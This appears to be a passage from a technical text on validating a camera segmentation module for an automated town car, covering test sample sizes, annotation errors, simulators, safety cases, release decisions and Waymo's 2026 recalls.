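The requirement for detecting the person in the town car's path sets a limit on missed encounters and a confidence level of 95 percent. These two numbers determine how many encounters the testers need.

### How many encounters a limit takes

Suppose the module misses each person with probability p and the encounters are independent. It then gets through n encounters without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−n × p) when p is small. A test supports the limit p at 95 percent confidence if a module exactly at the limit would pass no more than 5 percent of the time. Setting exp(−n × p) to 0.05 gives

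n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) traces this formula to an annex of ISO 21448, which uses it to set the distance for a road test.

Showing that a limit of 10⁻⁴ is met takes 30,000 encounters without a miss, and a limit of 10⁻⁸ takes 300 million. At ten encounters an hour, one car can collect 30,000 in a year of 3,000 driving hours. Collecting 300 million before approval would take the whole fleet of 10,000 cars a year.

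A test that allows no misses also fails many good modules. If testers allow k misses, they need the smallest m for which

exp(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!) ≤ 0.05

Here m is n × p, the number of misses to expect from a module exactly at the limit. For a limit of 10⁻⁴, this gives:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of passing if it is a tenth of the limit |
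|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% | over 99% |

A module whose miss rate is only slightly below its limit will probably fail any test short enough to be practical, so developers should aim for a much lower rate.

Testers have to set the number of encounters and allowed misses before they start. Suppose they plan to allow no misses in 30,000 encounters, but the module misses one person. They then extend the test to 47,400 encounters and accept the module if it misses nobody else. Under this procedure, a module with a miss rate exactly at the limit would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test. A team that wants to be able to continue needs a sequential test, which fixes the pass mark for every stage in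 advance.

The limit per encounter also depends on how often people step into the car's path, which is an estimate too. Under ISO 21448, a team can estimate the two rates separately and add up their error probabilities. With 97.5 percent confidence in each, the combined confidence is at least 95 percent, but the number of encounters needed rises from 30,000 to about 37,000.

### Why frames are not independent samples

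With ten useful frames per encounter, 3,000 encounters produce 30,000 frames. Putting the number of frames into the formula gives a limit of 10⁻⁴, but the evidence may support only 10⁻³.

Whether a second frame adds information depends on what causes the errors. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception components, compares two causes of errors in locating an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain can be independent from one frame to the next because the drops change, but an error caused by the car's reflective surface will continue in every frame. The grey coat at dusk is a problem of the second type.

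As a rough guide, m frames whose errors have a correlation of r are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent frames. Ten frames with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.1.

Counting encounters also reflects the danger better than counting frames. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car that sometimes failed to detect the vehicle it was following. The share of runs without a collision rose with the share of frames in which the car detected the vehicle, but only up to about 75 percent. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

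Testers need written rules for counting encounters, for example:

- An encounter starts when a person first meets the requirement's conditions on size, visibility, distance and region. It ends when the person leaves the region or the car has passed.
- Someone who disappears behind a van and reappears two seconds later is still part of the same encounter.
- People walking together count as one encounter, and missing any of them counts as a miss.
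- Repeated passes of the same person in the same clothes and light count once.

Separate encounters can still share a street, a camera and lighting conditions, so their misses may be correlated. If a drive produces 20 encounters whose misses have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as seven independent ones, and 30,000 encounters from such drives provide about as much as 10,300 independent ones. The test report should therefore state the number of drives, places and days as well as the number of encounters.

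### Empty cells and small datasets

Suppose one encounter in 500 involves a wheelchair user and, as before, one in 100 happens at dusk on a wet road. A test with 30,000 encounters then contains about 60 with wheelchair users, and probably one or none of those is at dusk on a wet road. Showing that the module misses fewer than 1 percent of wheelchair users in those conditions requires 300 such encounters, which means collecting about 15 million encounters from ordinary driving.

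Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, calculate the overall failure rate by multiplying each scenario type's failure rate by its share of operation and adding the results. If the wheelchair cell is left empty, no data rule out a miss rate of 100 percent there. The cell's share is one in 50,000, so it could add 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the overall rate, 2,000 times the budget for perception.

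The manufacturer has to stage these encounters, for instance with volunteers on a closed street at dusk. Traffic counts then give the cell's share of real driving. The people, chairs, clothes and streets have to vary, because 300 passes by the same three volunteers provide far less evidence than 300 independent encounters.

Public datasets are much too small to replace such tests. Even if every image showed a separate encounter and the module missed nobody, the 500 validation images of Cityscapes would only support a miss rate below 0.6 percent, and the 10,000 labelled images of BDD100K one below 0.03 percent. Searching larger collections is of limited help, since even SearchAD contains very few images of some rare classes.

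### Disagreement about outlines

The accuracy of all these counts depends on the annotators' labels. For *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), five annotators independently outlined objects in the same 186 images from kitchen videos. For objects that all five outlined, the average IoU between pairs of annotators was 90.3 percent. But for 187 of the 1,422 listed objects (13 percent), some annotators drew an outline and others did not.

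Annotators agree less on things without sharp edges. In *RipBench* (2026), a dataset of dangerous currents at beaches, two experts agreed on 95 to 98 percent of currents when agreement required an IoU of at least 50 percent, but on only 52 to 68 percent when it required at least 75 percent.

A person has sharper edges than a current, but a distant person covers few pixels. If one annotator outlines the 43-by-13-pixel person one pixel tighter on every side than another does, the IoU between the two outlines is 81 percent. A pass mark of 85 percent for people at that distance would therefore mostly measure differences in how annotators draw outlines. The town requirement avoids this problem because it covers only half of the person's pixels. Its two-pixel limit for the feet is more sensitive, because a one-pixel difference between annotators uses up half of it. A lidar measurement is a better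 reference for the distance.

### People the annotators missed

Missing labels are a bigger problem. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers mark every object they could find in four datasets, draw boxes around the objects and vote on their classes, with at least 11 votes per object. Experts then checked samples of the images and all 500 Cityscapes validation images for objects that were still missing.

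| Dataset | Visible objects missing from the original labels | Missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |

The figure for KITTI, an older set of German street scenes, includes objects in areas that its original annotators deliberately left out. In Cityscapes, the team found 5,249 missing boxes, of which 2,229 were for objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators had classified with high agreement. Small objects therefore account for many of the missing boxes. The person 40 metres from the town car is 43 pixels tall, and a one-metre-tall child at the same distance is only 25.

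The new labels changed the detectors' scores even though the detectors stayed the same. One detector's average precision fell from 74.7 to 26.7 percent on KITTI and rose from 38.1 to 44.4 percent on Cityscapes. The ranking of detectors stayed largely the same, so old labels are more useful for comparing modules than for checking whether one meets a fixed limit.

Missing labels can invalidate a claimed miss rate. If the labels omit one person in 1,000 and the module misses the same people, a test with 30,000 encounters records no misses although the module missed 30 people. This overlap is likely because people who are hard for the module to detect, such as someone in a grey coat on a grey road, are also hard for annotators to see. Without other evidence about unlabelled people, testers have to add the share of people who are unlabelled to the upper limit on the miss rate. A limit of 10⁻⁴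 is then possible only if the labels omit fewer than one person in 10,000.

Video makes this more realistic. Annotators can start with the frame in which a person is closest and follow them back to 40 metres, where they might never have noticed them in a single image. Lidar or a thermal camera can reveal others. Two annotators working separately also allow an estimate of how many people both overlooked. If one finds 9,800 people, the other 9,700, and 9,600 are on both lists, the estimated total is

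9,800 × 9,700 / 9,600 ≈ 9,902

The two lists together contain 9,900 people, so about two are missing. This estimate is too low if the same people are hard for both annotators to see.

Annotators should not start from the module's own output. In the 2026 re-annotation, annotators who saw a proposed class for an object in Cityscapes chose that class about six percentage points more often than annotators who saw no proposal. There was no such effect on KITTI, but a tester can't know beforehand whether it will occur.

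### Software that looks for label errors

Several methods search for label errors by comparing the labels with a network's predictions. *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets* (2022) uses the network's uncertainty about each connected region and finds overlooked objects and objects labelled with the wrong class in Cityscapes. *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model* (2023) scores whole images and finds areas of road, pavement, sky and car that annotators left unlabelled.

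Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, train a network to find errors that their software introduces by deleting labels, changing their class or adding false ones. The network found 96 percent of simulated errors in Cityscapes, and 40 percent of its proposals were correct. It found 70 percent of real errors, but only 6.6 percent of its proposals were correct, so a reviewer has to check about 15 proposals for every error found.

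Even the 70 percent figure overstates how well the method works. The reference list of 459 real errors came from reviewing the proposals of this method and the 2022 one, so it omits errors that both methods missed. The simulated errors in Cityscapes also covered at least 800 pixels each, while the person 40 metres from the town car fills at most 559. In the larger 2026 comparison, which tested methods for finding errors in box labels, ranking unexpected detections by confidence beat three specialised methods on all four datasets, but it found only 44 percent of the label errors on Cityscapes.

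These tools are useful for cleaning training data, where fixing even some errors helps. For the test set, they can supplement a second full round of annotation but can't replace it. Testers should also review a random sample of the module's apparent successes. If they re-examine only its misses, they will correct the label errors that lower its score and leave the ones that raise it.

### Rules for the test data

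*Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) lists safety concerns about neural networks in driving, including poor separation of training and test data and test data that don't represent real use. Testers have to keep whole cities out of the training data. They also have to separate the data by time, because frames recorded minutes apart contain the same people in the same clothes. The test set should come from different weeks and seasons, and from several units of the camera. If the network started from a pretrained one, the pretrained network may have been trained on public street images, so the final test needs unpublished images.

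The test set also has to cover every cell of the ODD. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) lists what a test case should contain, including an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps and expected results. A team could record these details for each cell to show which cells have no test case.

Repeated testing can produce a misleading pass, even with a perfect test set. A module exactly at its limit has a 5 percent chance of passing one test, but if a team submits ten such versions, each to a fresh set, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent. Reusing one set is worse, because developers can fix the misses they have seen without improving anything else. A separate group should therefore keep the final test set, record every use, and release details of individual misses only after moving those encounters to the development data. All thresholds, including the monitor's, must be final before the test.

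The records for each encounter should answer these questions:

| Record | What it lets an assessor check |
|---|---|
| Date, place and route | Whether the same scene is in the training data |
| Camera, lens and software versions | Whether the images match those of the car on sale |
| Measured light, rain and visibility | Whether the encounter is in the right ODD cell |
| Reason for selection | Whether the sample represents ordinary driving |
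| Annotators, instructions and corrections | Whether someone changed labels after seeing the results |
| Earlier uses | Whether developers could have tuned the module to it |

Engineers can easily lose track of why they selected particular encounters for testing. If they collected encounters because an older module had failed on them, the miss rate on those encounters is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary driving.

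### What artificial images can show

Simulators and image generators can cheaply produce labelled images to fill empty cells, but the evidence is mixed on whether results from these images carry over to real roads. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared how segmentation networks performed on images with 15 kinds of artificial damage and on real images of bad conditions. The two sets of results correlated strongly when averaged over all kinds of damage. Performance on artificial snow also tracked real performance closely, but performance on artificial fog and brightness changes tracked it only weakly.

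*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found the same pattern using ACDC as the real images, and concluded that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions. This conclusion is wrong for a safety test. If three modules miss 1, 2 and 3 percent of people on real roads and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 percent in artificial images, the correlation is perfect, but every artificial result is too low by a factor of ten. The weak result for brightness also suggests that artificial images may be a poor substitute for real ones at night, when segmentation is at its worst.

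*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) claims that generated images help compare how robust networks are, especially when conditions differ greatly from the training data. In tests with unknown objects, the most realistic insertions gave the best estimates, so someone has to check the images by eye.

Automatic checks can introduce a bias. Edits to one object often alter its surroundings, so Yin and colleagues discard poor images and then use another segmentation network to exclude damaged regions from scoring. If that network can't recognise a person in a grey coat, the filter may treat a good image of one as damaged and remove the case the test was meant to include.

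### Checking a simulator against the road

Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check. The difference between the failure rates in simulation and on the road must stay within a chosen tolerance, with a chosen confidence. In their invented example, the tolerance is two percentage points and the confidence 95 percent:

| Test | Scenarios | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the difference is within tolerance |
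|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 500 | 17 | 3.4% | – |
| Simulator | 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Simulator, more runs | 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 2,000 | 58 | 2.9% | just over 95% |

The team then runs 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and gets a rate between 2.7 and 3.0 percent. That range is about a tenth as wide as the road test's (1.8 to 5.0 percent), but it describes only the simulator. The two-point tolerance still applies to the road, and it is 200 times the module's limit of 10⁻⁴. When failures are as rare as that limit requires, 500 road scenarios will usually contain none, and a simulator that is wrong in the same direction as the small sample can pass the check. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and also want evidence about the simulator's physics and development.

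A segmentation module can have the same failure rate in simulation as on the road but fail in different cases. A team can test for this by rebuilding real encounters in the simulator. If the module misses 20 of 1,000 people on the road and 20 of their simulated copies, but only five are the same, the simulator matches the real miss rate but predicts only a quarter of the real misses.

The standard ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which ISO published in October 2026, provides a common procedure for qualifying simulators. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes three levels of assessment, covering the simulator's performance, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. The result can support an approval under UN Regulation No. 185, which requires proof that test environments are credible.

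The standard's scope excludes the validation of individual simulation models, such as sensor models (ISO, 2026), although this validation matters most for segmentation. A simulator could therefore qualify even if its virtual camera renders wet asphalt at dusk with too much contrast. The manufacturer has to validate the camera model separately, by comparing real images from the car's own camera with paired simulated images.

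### Combining module, fleet and vehicle tests

Replaying recorded encounters through the module is the cheapest way to count misses, and the team can repeat it for each development version, but it can't show how the car responds. Track tests with a dummy pedestrian can. Their main purpose is to check the delays, braking and fusion rules that the hazard derivation assumed, because 300 successful runs only support a failure rate below 1 percent.

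Fleet cars can collect far more encounters by running the module in the background while a person drives. If they upload only the moments when the camera and lidar disagree, the data will never include a person whom both missed. They therefore also have to upload some moments chosen at random, and annotators have to search these for people without seeing either channel's output.

The team also has to divide its effort between ordinary and unusual scenes. It can split tests equally across conditions or sample them through random driving, and Zhao and colleagues show that neither approach is always better at finding faults. Suppose a team runs 36,000 tests across the 36 cells. An equal split puts 1,000 in each cell, while random driving puts 360 in a cell with 1 percent of encounters and 7,200 in a cell with 20 percent. The equal split is therefore better at finding a weakness in rare conditions,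 such as dusk on wet roads, while random driving is better at finding one in common conditions.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten road tests, including simulation, redundancy and the use of prior knowledge. All had serious weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. They also cite a draft ISO document that suggests roughly as much road testing for Level 3 systems as for current driver assistance. That much testing may be affordable, but it can't demonstrate a much lower failure rate.

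The central objection to a limit such as 10⁻⁸ is that testing alone cannot demonstrate such reliability, and Zhao and colleagues agree. They discuss conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with what a team already has reason to believe and assumes the least favourable case that fits those beliefs. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this approach to a vehicle that moves to new conditions, so that failure-free driving in the old conditions still provides some evidence of reliability in the new ones.

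The gain is real but limited. Suppose a team is 90 percent sure before testing that perception misses at most one person in 10⁹. In the least favourable case, the true rate is either exactly 10⁻⁹ or just above the limit of 10⁻⁸. After n encounters without a miss, the odds that the limit holds are

9 × exp(n × 9 × 10⁻⁹) to 1

Reaching 95 percent still takes about 83 million encounters, and the team would have to justify its initial 90 percent.

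A manufacturer can realistically use testing to show that the segmentation module's failure rate is no higher than about 10⁻⁴. Meeting the 10⁻⁸ target therefore requires a second channel that rarely misses the same people as the module.

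## Deciding on release and watching the module in service

Testing alone can't show that perception meets its 10⁻⁸ budget, so the manufacturer also needs arguments about the other sensors, the brakes and the operating conditions. These arguments go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### The parts of a safety case

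Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, build their safety case with a method called Assurance 2.0. A claim states what must be true, and its context gives the conditions. Sub-claims break the claim into parts that evidence can support. A "defeater" is a reason to doubt the argument, and the team must answer it or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

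Their top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. They replace it with a claim that is easier to test, that the vehicle meets all its requirements. This works only if the requirements are complete and correct, so they add that as a separate claim. In the town example, that claim covers the estimate of ten encounters an hour. If the true number is 100, a vehicle that meets every requirement will still fail ten times as often as the manufacturer intended.

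The framework then divides the argument by development phase, by step within each phase, and by factors such as people, tools and methods. This makes a good checklist, but an entry under every heading doesn't show that the evidence is strong. Chen and colleagues also note that engineers sometimes write a safety argument to document decisions they have already made. Writing down the doubts before the final tests makes this harder to do.

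### One branch for the person in the path

This branch covers a town street at dusk, with a wet road, street lighting and speeds of up to 50 km/h. The claim is that perception detects a person in the vehicle's path too late, or not at all, in at most one in 10⁸ encounters. The evidence below is invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The module misses at most one person in 10,000 | 30,000 encounters without a miss | Annotators may have overlooked the same people |
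| The lidar misses at most one in 10,000 of the people the module misses | 3,000 provoked module misses, all caught by the lidar, and an analysis of its beams | A wet, dark coat reflects little laser light |
| Either channel alone can make the car brake | Tests that delete the person from one channel's output | The extra frames for confirming a single channel may take too long |
| The car needs at most 28.5 metres from first detection, including the margin | Track tests with a dummy on wet asphalt | Customers' tyres wear down |

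The testing in the first row is expensive but possible. If dusk lasts half an hour and each car has ten encounters an hour, 100 test cars would need about 60 wet evenings to complete it.

The second row is weaker. Catching all 3,000 provoked misses only supports a limit of one in 1,000, so the two test results together give

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

That is ten times the budget, and service data won't close the gap soon. Only 1 percent of encounters happen in these conditions, so the fleet of 10,000 cars would need about 100 years to collect 30,000 module misses in them.

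The case for the last factor of ten therefore rests on physics. The lidar supplies its own light, and even a child one metre tall returns about 20 points at 40 metres. Dark clothing might return too few points, which the team can check by measuring a soaked grey coat on a test track. Whether this evidence is enough remains a matter of judgement, and the team should state that in the safety case and name the person who made the judgement. If the assessors don't accept the analysis, the manufacturer should exclude wet roads at dusk from the ODD.

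### An acceptance sheet

The manufacturer should fix the acceptance sheet, like the thresholds, before the final test. This illustrative version uses the town car's numbers.

| Item | Pass | Restrict | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the module misses | At most 1 in 10,000 in every ODD cell | Some cells fail, and the car can recognise them | A cell fails that the car can't recognise |
| People both channels miss | None in the provoked tests, and assessors accept the analysis | Assessors reject the analysis for some conditions | Both miss the same person and nobody can explain why |
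| Misses without a monitor alarm | At most 10% in every cell | More than 10% in cells the car can recognise | More than 10% overall |
| Needless emergency stops | At most 1 per 10,000 hours | Too many at places the map can exclude | Too many overall |
| Test data | Data for every cell, from a set the developers never saw | Some cells have no data | Developers tuned the module to the final test set |
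| Known doubts | Someone has answered or formally accepted each one | A restriction would remove the doubt | A serious doubt about the whole ODD remains open |

The release decision depends on the worst row, so a low false-alarm rate can't make up for missed people. A module that passes everything except the lidar analysis for wet roads at dusk gets a restricted release. The manufacturer must then show that the car can detect rain at dusk and end automated driving safely.

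The head of development shouldn't decide on the release alone, because that person also answers for the launch date. A safety officer outside the project should be able to stop the release by giving a written reason, without winning a vote. Only the company's board should be able to overrule the officer, and it should record why. Once the cars are on the road, an engineer on duty should be able to restrict the fleet immediately. Lifting the restriction should require new evidence and approval from more than one person.

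### What to record in service

| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements between channels | People or objects that only one channel found | Anything that both missed |
| Monitor alarms, with the images | Conditions in which the module is unsure | Errors with high confidence |
| Hard braking and swerving | Late detections and ghost objects | Misses that happened to cause no danger |
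| Objects with an unknown or frequently changing label | New kinds of vehicle, clothing or street furniture | New objects that the module confidently gives an old label |
| All of these rates by place, season and ODD cell | Gradual drift, such as more misses when people put on winter coats | Changes in places where the cars rarely drive |

If the module misses one person in 10,000, the fleet will log nearly 600 such disagreements a week, far more than any test programme collects. People whom both channels missed are harder to find. Most are detected eventually, because they fill more of the image as the car approaches. Software can look for people whom every channel detected late, go back through the stored images to a distance of 40 metres, and send the sequence to an annotator. Randomly chosen recordings are still needed to find people whom no channel ever detected.

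The mix of driving conditions also needs watching. In early winter, dusk may coincide with the evening rush hour. If the share of encounters at dusk on wet roads rises from 1 to 5 percent, the number of misses in those conditions grows fivefold even though the module hasn't changed.

### Triggers for restricting the ODD

A trigger has to distinguish a real change from chance variation. Suppose the cars in one city drive 20,000 hours a week. At the permitted rate of one needless emergency stop per 10,000 hours, the manufacturer expects two stops a week. Chance alone produces seven or more in less than one week in 200, so seven is a reasonable trigger. However, the whole fleet is equivalent to about 29 such cities, and one of them would reach seven by chance about every eight weeks. The first response should therefore be local and mild.

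One missed person can be enough evidence of a problem. The budget allows the fleet to fail to respond to a person three times a year in total, and 0.03 times a year at dusk on wet roads. If the fleet meets its budget in those conditions, the chance of even one such failure in a year is about 3 percent, so waiting for a second to confirm the pattern would be hard to defend.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for lifting it |
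|---|---|---|
| Perception fails to detect a person in time | Exclude those conditions for the whole fleet | The team knows the cause, and the cell passes a new test |
| Seven needless emergency stops in one city in a week | Limit the speed there and return to the previous software if it had fewer | The cause is clear and the rate is back within its limit |
| Channel disagreements in a cell exceed the expected number by three standard deviations | Limit the speed in that cell | Annotators have reviewed the recordings |
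| The module misses the same new type of object twice | Limit the speed where the object is common | The object is in the test set and the module meets its limit |
| The weather or place has no tested cell | Don't start automated driving | The cell passes its first test |

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo's recalls show how such restrictions work in practice. The company files a report on each with the US regulator, NHTSA.

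NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo vehicle that came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. The vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. That same day, Waymo restricted driving in places and weather with a high flood risk. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall, which was filed in May and covered 3,791 driving systems. As a first remedy, Waymo reduced the operational design domain (ODD) through weather limits and map changes while it worked on a permanent fix.

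The June recall covered 3,871 systems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April when vehicles did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving and introduced countermeasures, but on 18 May seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. The company began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

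The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November, before the last three incidents, to reduce exposure to closed lanes.

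California's Department of Motor Vehicles then changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to exclude freeways. Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other markets, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on the remedy.

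None of this establishes a segmentation failure. The May and June filings leave the cause field blank and name no component smaller than the automated driving system. NHTSA coded the component in the June recall only as self-driving software. In the flood, the vehicle detected the water, so the failure described was in its response. According to the June filing, the system in the construction-zone events may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" for the closed lanes in November, but recognition can fail in the map, in sign reading, in object detection or in the software that interprets a row of cones.

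Waymo restricted its vehicles quickly, often within a day, but found it harder to judge when to lift the restrictions. The 13 events behind the June recall happened on only three days, probably because cars with the same software respond to the same closure in the same way. They are weaker evidence of how often the system fails than 13 independent events would be, but they show how quickly one weakness can affect many cars.

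If an event used to happen every T days, it takes about 30 × T days without another event, with the same amount of driving, to show with 95 percent confidence that a fix has cut the rate to a tenth. Eight incidents in 37 days is one every 4.6 days, so this would take about 140 days, and longer if the events come in clusters. Supervised test drives past real closures could provide some of this evidence before passengers return to the freeway.

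The California decision also shows why the worst row of an acceptance sheet should decide the outcome. Waymo says that its vehicles cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department still found Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because its vehicles repeatedly entered construction zones, even though the company had already taken corrective action. Both can be true because an average injury rate reveals little about the danger to road crews in construction zones.

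### Approving a retrained module

An update can also create a new weakness. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) documents one, again without attributing it to segmentation. Waymo's vehicles already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses, but a fault appeared only after an August 2025 software release changed how the vehicles predicted what other road users would do. The software then classified some vehicles that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

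Waymo found the first known case through field monitoring and finished installing a fix in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents under review had happened after it was installed (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

Retraining a segmentation network changes all its weights at once, so a team can't assume that any class or condition is unaffected. In this invented example, the retrained module looks better:

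| Conditions | Share of encounters | Misses per 10,000, old module | Misses per 10,000, new module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk, wet road | 1% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| All others | 99% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 100% | 1.0 | 0.74 |

The new module lowers the average miss rate by a quarter but is five times as likely as the old one to miss the person in the grey coat. A cautious rollout would probably not reveal the higher risk. If 100 cars run the new module for a week, they have about 58,000 encounters, but only about 580 are at dusk on wet roads. In those 580, the module misses 0.3 people on average.

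Regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken something that worked, therefore need a result for each class in each cell. The most sensitive method is to replay the same recordings through both modules and count only the people on whom they differ. Suppose the new module misses eight people the old one found, and finds one the old one missed. If the modules were equally good, a split at least that bad would occur 2 percent of the time. An engineer should also look at each of the eight missed people, because they may share a feature, such as coat colour.

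Replay also lets a manufacturer reuse some of its earlier evidence. The new module's miss rate can't exceed

old miss rate + share of encounters in which only the new module misses the person

Measuring the second term needs few new labels, because the old module's detections serve as the reference and annotators only have to check the differences. Suppose labelled tests have shown that the old module's miss rate is at most 10⁻⁴, and the new module detects everyone the old one did in about 370,000 replayed encounters. With 97.5 percent confidence in each term, the new miss rate is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ with 95 percent confidence. This is slightly over the limit, so the method works only if the old module met the limit by some margin. The bound also grows with every update and doubles after ten, so the team needs a new labelled test from time to time.

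Other evidence depends on what the update changed:

| Evidence | After retraining the network |
|---|---|
| Hazard derivation, braking tests, counts of encounters | Still valid if the vehicle and the ODD are the same |
| Recordings and their labels | Reusable for regression tests if the camera is the same, but the final test needs unseen data |
| Miss and false-alarm counts | Valid only for the old module, except through the replay bound |
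| Monitor thresholds and calibration | The team has to measure them again |
| Overlap between module and lidar misses | The team has to measure it again, because the new module misses different people |

Chen and colleagues treat updating the safety case as part of every change to a deployed system. For the retrained module, this means replacing the first two rows of evidence in the branch for the person at dusk before the new version reaches a customer's car.
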